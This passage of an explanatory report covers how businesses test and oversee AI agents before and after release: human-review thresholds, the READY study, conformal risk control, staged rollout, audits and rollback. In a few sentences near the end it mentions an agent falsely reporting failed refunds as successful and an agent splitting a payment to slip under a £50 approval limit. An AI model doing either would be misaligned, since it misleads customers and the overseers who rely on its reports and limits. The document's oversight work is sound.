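An assistant with a true failure rate of 2% has less than a 4% chance of meeting the limits on failures, while one with a true rate of 1% has about a 97% chance. These figures account for the extra 1,000 answers, but they assume the retailer extends the test no more than once.

*AgentAssay* (2026), a framework for testing agents, sends inconclusive results to people for review, since a team may be willing to accept such results with human oversight. For the policy assistant, collecting more data is a better first step, because a manager looking at 14 failures has no more evidence than the test provided. Zeloni and colleagues never treat a missing result as a pass, and the retailer should likewise count an answer as a failure if reviewers can't settle its label.

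A restriction should match the problem. If the assistant fails on returns from abroad, employees take over those questions. If it gives too few complete answers, the retailer opens it only to as many customers as its staff can support. If developers remove a troublesome topic after seeing the results, they have to test the narrower assistant on new questions before declaring that it has passed.

If the retailer withholds a version of the assistant, the next one needs a new qualification set, and the record must show how many versions came before it. Approval ends when the model, the prompt or the search component changes. When a policy changes, employees answer questions about it until the assistant has passed a test on the new policy.

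## Qualifying an agent together with its human reviewers

The retailer's rule for its policy assistant allows a restricted release, in which employees take over the topics where the assistant fails. Agents that take actions usually need a similar arrangement. A refund agent that is right three times in four can't work alone, but it may still be useful if people handle most of the cases it would get wrong. The retailer would then release the agent with a rule for human review, so it has to test the two together.

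*READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a framework for qualifying an agent together with its human reviewers, called Reliable Enterprise Agent Deployment (READY). A company uses it to work out how much human review an agent needs to reach a chosen level of reliability, and what that review costs.

### Choosing a review rule and testing it

The company first defines success and sets a target for reliability, which is the share of cases that end correctly after any review. For the refund agent, success would mean the right order, the right amount and a true report. The company then randomly splits a representative set of cases into a development set and a qualification set.

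In the first phase, the agent works through the cases alone. For each run, the company records whether the agent succeeded, what the run cost, and a signal that will also be available in live use, such as the agent's stated confidence.

In the second phase, the company compares review rules on the development cases. A simple rule accepts a result if the agent's confidence reaches a threshold and sends the rest to a person. This rule applies after the agent has finished, so the company can try many thresholds on the same saved runs. The company then chooses the cheapest rule that meets the target.

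In the third phase, the company freezes the rule and tests it once on the qualification set. The rule passes only if the lower confidence bound on reliability reaches the target. If it fails, the company can't adjust the threshold and try again on the same cases.

The reliability of the agent and its reviewers together is

R = c·a + (1 − c)·h

where c is coverage (the share of cases accepted without review), a is the accuracy of the accepted work, and h is the share of reviewed cases that end correctly. If the agent handles 70% of cases alone and gets 82% of those right, R is 86% when h is 95%, but 81% when h is 80%.

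Suppose the refund agent is right on 75% of all cases, a run costs 20p and a review costs £3. (These figures are invented.) The retailer compares four rules:

| Rule | Coverage | Accuracy of accepted work | R if h = 95% | R if h = 80% | Cost per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | 100% | 75% | 75% | 75% | £0.20 |
| Low threshold | 70% | 82% | 86% | 81% | £1.10 |
| High threshold | 40% | 90% | 93% | 84% | £2.00 |
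| Review everything | 0% | – | 95% | 80% | £3.20 |

If the target is 85%, the retailer would choose the low threshold with the better reviewers. With the weaker reviewers, none of the four rules meets the target, and reviewing everything is less reliable than either threshold because the agent's most confident work is better than the reviewers' work.

The value of h depends on how many errors the reviewers catch. Under the low threshold, the agent is right on about 59% of the cases it sends to review, so a reviewer who approves everything has an h of about 59%. If reviewers never change a correct refund, they must catch and correct about half of the agent's errors to reach an h of 80%, and about 88% of them to reach 95%.

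All of this assumes that a person can still intervene after the agent has finished. In the coat example, the agent had already paid before it wrote its report. The retailer can avoid this by having the agent propose a refund and wait for approval. If people step in during a run, their decisions change what the agent does next, so saved runs no longer show how a different rule would perform. The retailer would have to test each candidate rule with real or simulated reviewers. Chatrath and colleagues describe this kind of test but did not carry one out.

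### The clinical-audit study

Chatrath and colleagues tried READY on 750 questions about patients' hospital records. One question is whether an intensive-care patient developed acute kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. The agent must find the evidence, apply the clinical standard, and answer yes, no, or one of two kinds of "indeterminate". An indeterminate answer can be correct, so the case doesn't automatically go to a person.

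The team ran 16 systems on every case, used half the cases for development and half for qualification, and set a reliability target of 76%. Each system's stated confidence determined which of its answers went to review. The table shows six of the systems. Accuracy alone comes from the development cases, and the other figures come from the qualification cases.

| System | Accuracy alone | Sent to review | Estimated reliability | Lower bound | Lowest h at which it qualifies |
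|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 75.7% | 21.3% | 84.3% | 81.1% | 66.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.5% | 29.6% | 85.6% | 82.6% | 67.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.8% | 39.2% | 82.8% | 79.7% | 80.5% |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 69.9% | 41.6% | 79.6% | 76.4% | 89.0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 75.7% | 10.9% | 76.2% | 72.5% | none |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 70.9% | 100% | 90.0% | 90.0% | 76.0% |

GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 were almost equally accurate alone, but GPT-5.4 needed about a third more human review. Claude's confidence predicted its errors better than GPT-5.4's did, with an AUROC of 0.68 against 0.60. Across all 16 systems, accuracy and the AUROC of stated confidence were almost unrelated, so a retailer can't infer from an agent's accuracy how well its confidence will identify cases for review.

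GLM-5.2 needed the least review. Its estimated reliability was above the target, but the lower bound of that estimate was not. Gemini-3.1-Pro used only five different confidence values, and no threshold short of full review met the target on the development cases, so it qualified only with a person reviewing every case.

Coarse confidence values also make comparisons at a single target unreliable. Qwen-3.7-Plus and MiniMax-M3 had the same accuracy, and Qwen's confidence was the better signal, yet Qwen needed a review rate of 61.9%, compared with 33.9% for MiniMax. This was because Qwen's nearest available threshold gave a reliability of 87.4%, far above the target. The gap between GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 might therefore differ at another target.

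A target of 76% is low for medical work. The published figures imply that about 16% of the answers accepted from Claude Sonnet 5 without review were wrong, and that these errors made up 11% of all its cases. At a target of 85%, every system needed review in more than 90% of cases. Part of that increase comes from the study's method, which required each rule to exceed the target by five percentage points on the development cases, to guard against choosing a threshold that had done well by luck. An 85% target therefore meant reaching 90%, the highest accuracy possible under the study's assumption about reviewers.

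Chatrath and colleagues assumed that reviewers would be right 90% of the time (h = 90%), but no clinician reviewed any of the cases. They state this openly and publish the lowest h at which each system would still qualify, so readers can try other values. At 90%, 15 of the 16 systems qualify, including Gemini-3.1-Pro with its full review. At 80%, 12 qualify, and at 75%, only five do.

The formula also treats h as the same whichever cases go to review. Chatrath and colleagues point out that a stricter rule may leave human reviewers with harder cases, on which they may do worse.

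All the authors are affiliated with Scale AI, which sells data and evaluation services to AI developers, and several of them also built the clinical benchmark. The company therefore benefits if businesses see tests of this kind as necessary. Anyone can check the arithmetic, but the choice of benchmark and target and the assumption about reviewers need independent testing.

### How well people catch errors

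An h of 90% may be too optimistic. For one of the business agents discussed earlier, human reviewers were right in only 67.9% of cases. If clinicians had an h that low, only GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 would qualify at the 76% target. This shows how much the result depends on clinicians' h, which nobody measured. The tasks are different, so the 67.9% figure doesn't predict how clinicians would do.

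*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis of 106 studies cited by Chatrath and colleagues, found that people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. A combination can still beat both. In the refund example with weaker reviewers, it reaches 84% at the high threshold, compared with 75% for the agent alone and 80% for the reviewers alone. This requires a signal that sends the right cases to reviewers, and reviewers who correct more errors than they introduce.

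Fluent writing can make errors harder to notice. McVerry (2026), in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, reports on a study by Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar in which people were more likely to trust a chatbot the more conversational it was, even when its information was "ridiculously wrong". The researchers think the conversational style weakened people's usual belief that machines lack human intuition, and that verification tools could restore some scepticism. The study concerned users' trust, so it doesn't give an error rate for trained reviewers. Employees who check refunds know they are looking for mistakes, but they too may read a polished explanation before they look at the order.

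The retailer should therefore measure h itself. It can have a second employee rework a random sample of reviewed cases without seeing the first reviewer's decision. If the first reviewers were right in 180 of 200 cases, h is 90%, but the lower 95% confidence bound is about 86%. Using the lower figure in the formula, as Chatrath and colleagues suggest, allows for the small sample.

Planted errors give a more direct measure of what reviewers miss. Suppose the retailer adds 100 false refund proposals to the review queue over a month, and reviewers catch 80. Their true catch rate is probably between 71% and 87%. The planted proposals should resemble the agent's real errors, such as a valid refund for the wrong order, since an absurd amount would be too easy to spot. Each one also needs a marker that stops the payment system from paying it if a reviewer approves it.

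The design of the review screen also affects how well reviewers catch errors. If the screen shows the agent's explanation and an "approve" button, reviewers can approve a refund without opening the order. The retailer could ask them to enter the order number and amount before they see the agent's proposal. This takes longer, but it reveals any disagreement between the reviewer's entry and the proposal. The retailer should measure h at the workload it expects, because a reviewer who catches most errors at 20 cases a day may miss a much larger share at 200.

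### Setting a threshold with a guarantee

READY needs one set of cases to choose a threshold and a second to test it. Conformal risk control can provide a statistical guarantee from a single labelled set, called the calibration set, and works with any model and any confidence score. *SCP-NL2TL* (2026) applies the method to a system that translates instructions into formal logic, and describes it as accepting as much as possible while keeping the expected loss within a set limit.

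For the refund agent, a case has a loss of 1 if the retailer accepts a wrong refund without review, and 0 otherwise. The retailer ranks n labelled cases by the agent's confidence and lowers the threshold as far as it can while

(accepted errors + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

where α is the budget. The added 1 in the numerator allows for the possibility that the next case is an accepted error. With 1,000 cases and a budget of 2%, the retailer can accept 19 errors, since 20/1,001 is just under 2%.

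The 2% in the guarantee is a share of all cases, so the error rate among accepted refunds can be higher. If the retailer accepts only 250 of the 1,000 cases, 19 errors are 7.6% of the accepted refunds. The basic method can't limit this rate directly because it needs a loss that never rises as the threshold becomes stricter. *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026) explains that the rate falls when one more correct answer is accepted and rises when one more wrong answer is accepted. The paper describes methods adapted to limit the rate, including COIN, which sets the threshold using an upper confidence bound on the error rate among accepted answers.

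Second, the guarantee is an average over all the calibration sets the retailer might have drawn. With 19 accepted errors in 1,000 cases, the true rate would exceed 2% for just under half of those sets. A retailer that wants 95% confidence in its own threshold would need to stop at 12 accepted errors.

*Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) also uses this method to control how many hallucinations a checker misses. If the retailer has 40 labelled hallucinations and wants to catch at least 90% on average, it can choose a threshold at which the checker misses no more than three of the 40, since (3 + 1)/41 is just under 10%.

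Some systems use thresholds chosen on separate cases but claim no such guarantee. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) explicitly takes this approach. This is a reasonable way to choose a threshold if the retailer then tests the threshold on a qualification set, as in READY.

### When the cases change

The guarantee in conformal risk control requires exchangeability, meaning that shuffling the calibration cases and future cases together would not change their joint probability. Changing the prompt can break this condition. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) tested a threshold set for a 10% error budget on changed prompts. The error rate was 7.8% with more formal wording, but rose to 20.3% with an instruction to reason step by step, because the old threshold accepted many answers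 the model was uncertain about. Resetting the threshold with a few hundred labelled examples from the step-by-step prompt reduced the error rate to 6.7%.

*Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026), a paper on agents' tool calls, gives a limit on how much a change in cases can add to the error rate:

new error rate ≤ α + TV

TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the old and new distributions give to any event. If 5% of the retailer's requests are now about a new product line unlike anything in the calibration set, and the other requests stay the same, TV is 5%. With a budget of 2%, the error rate could then be as high as 7%. The retailer can't calculate TV precisely for changes it hasn't noticed, so the formula is more useful for planning than for monitoring.

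An overall budget, like an overall test result, can hide a high error rate in a small group, even if the cases stay the same. If returns from abroad make up a tenth of cases and account for all the accepted errors, an overall rate of 2% means a 20% rate for those returns. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* addresses this problem by setting separate thresholds for the different roles that fields play in a tool call. The retailer could likewise set a separate threshold for returns from abroad, but it would have to label enough of them.

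Thresholds that adjust themselves are only a partial solution. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) tested an adaptive method on different kinds of questions from those used for calibration. One test moved from science and technology questions to humanities questions. The allowed error rate was 10%, and every model exceeded it without abstention. Even when abstentions counted as free of error, between 9 and 12 of the 16 transfers exceeded the limit, depending on how quickly the threshold adjusted. The error rate among the answers given is higher. If a model answers half the questions and its errors amount to 10% of all questions, 20% of its answers are wrong.

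An adaptive threshold also needs data on which accepted results were wrong. The retailer's customers report only a few of these errors, so a threshold that relied on complaints would become too lenient. Having people check a random sample of accepted work gives better feedback.

### Releasing the agent in stages

Chatrath and colleagues leave monitoring after release outside READY's scope. The retailer can limit the damage from situations that its test missed by giving the agent more freedom in steps. Suppose it receives 10,000 refund requests a month and has a much better agent than the one above, with errors in only 1% of the work that it accepts without review. It might proceed as follows:

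| Stage | What the agent may do | When it may move on |
|---|---|---|
| Shadow running | Propose refunds while employees handle every request | It meets the error limits on 1,000 live requests |
| Approval | Pay refunds for 5% of customers, each after a person approves it | Reviewers' measured success is at least the value used in the qualification test |
| Limited autonomy | Pay small refunds for the same customers without approval if its confidence reaches the threshold | Four weeks of audits stay within the limit |
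| Wider use | Do the same for more customers | Each increase follows another four weeks within the limit |

In shadow running, the agent receives real requests but can't affect customers. An employee handles each request without seeing the agent's proposal, and the retailer compares the employee's decision with the proposal. When they differ, a second employee decides which was right. The retailer should also check a sample of the cases where they match, because the agent and the employee may both have relied on the same outdated policy.

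In shadow running, the agent can't ask the customer questions and receives only simulated replies from the payment system. If every simulated payment succeeds, the retailer won't learn how the agent reports failed ones. The next stage uses real conversations and payments, but a person still approves each refund. The 5% of customers should be chosen at random, since volunteers or staff may make simpler requests.

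### Limits on actions that can't be undone

A wrong draft does little harm if a person deletes it in time, but the retailer may never recover money sent to the wrong account. The agent's permissions should therefore depend on how easily someone can reverse an action.

The retailer might let the agent look up orders freely and pay up to £50 per order without approval, but bar it from changing customers' bank details. A total limit of £2,000 a day would cap wrong refunds at £4,000 if a fault went unnoticed over a weekend. The payment system should enforce these limits, because a model may not follow an instruction in its prompt. The £50 limit has to cover all payments on an order combined, or the agent could pay £95 in two parts without approval.

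A delay can make some actions reversible. If the payment system holds each refund for a day, an employee who finds an error can cancel every similar refund still on hold. With this delay, the agent's message to the customer should describe the refund as pending, since "I have refunded £95" would be false.

### Audits and conditions for rollback

Once the agent pays refunds without approval, the retailer should regularly audit a random sample of the runs that nobody reviewed. While the agent serves 5% of customers, employees can check all of these runs. Later, they might check 200 a week and pause the agent if at least seven are wrong.

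If the true error rate stays at 1%, this rule has about a 0.4% chance of a false alarm each week, or 20% over a year. If the rate jumps to 5%, the first weekly audit has an 88% chance of triggering a pause, but if it rises only to 2%, the chance is 11%. The retailer can catch smaller rises more often by also pooling four weeks of audits. A limit of 15 errors in 800 runs would detect a rise to 2% about 63% of the time.

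Some warning signs can be detected without human labels. A program can compare every refund the agent reports with the payment log. It can also track how often the agent sends cases to review and the distribution of the agent's stated confidence. A sudden change in either may mean that customers are asking for different things, for example when people return Christmas presents in January. Such a change is a good reason to audit more cases and recalculate the threshold, although it doesn't prove that errors have increased.

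Rollback means returning to an earlier version or sending all requests to employees. The retailer should write down the conditions before release and name someone who can act on them at any hour. They could include:

- any prohibited error, such as a refund to another customer's account
- an audit result above the weekly or four-week limit
- any reported refund that is missing from the payment log
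- a review queue that employees can't clear within a day

The last condition matters because reviewers who fall behind may start approving cases without checking them, which lowers h.

The retailer should save the model version, prompt, tools and threshold together, because restoring only the old model would create a combination that nobody had tested. The provider may have withdrawn the old model, so employees need to be able to take over from the agent. After a rollback, the retailer still has to stop unfinished runs safely and use the logs to find customers who received a wrong refund or a false promise.

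### Which changes need a new test

Chatrath and colleagues treat a qualification as a claim about one combination of agent, task and review rule. They distinguish changes that require only a new calculation from those that require running the agent again. The last row of the table below adds a case that follows from the formula.

| What changes | What the retailer has to do |
|---|---|
| Reliability target, cost of review or assumed h | Recalculate from the saved runs |
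| Definition of success or grading rule | Regrade the saved runs if they contain everything the new rule requires; otherwise run the agent again |
| Model, prompt, tools, harness or kinds of request | Run the agent again and repeat the full procedure |
| Reviewers, their workload or the review screen | Measure h again and recalculate |

If recalculating changes the threshold, the retailer needs new qualification cases, because it has already seen the results on the old ones. Changes to tools can be easy to overlook. For example, if the payment system stops returning an explicit error when a refund fails, the agent may start reporting failed refunds as successful.

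A full test after every small edit to a prompt would be slow and expensive. The retailer can instead collect several edits into one release and first run the new version on saved errors, rejecting it if old problems return. Only versions that pass this check need a new qualification set. An urgent edit still needs the full test, but until the edited version passes, people can decide whether to approve each refund it proposes.

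A hosted model can change while keeping the same name, so the retailer should use a fixed version if the provider offers one, and run the same small set of test cases every day. If the results change by more than the usual variation between runs, the agent should go back to the approval stage until the retailer retests it.
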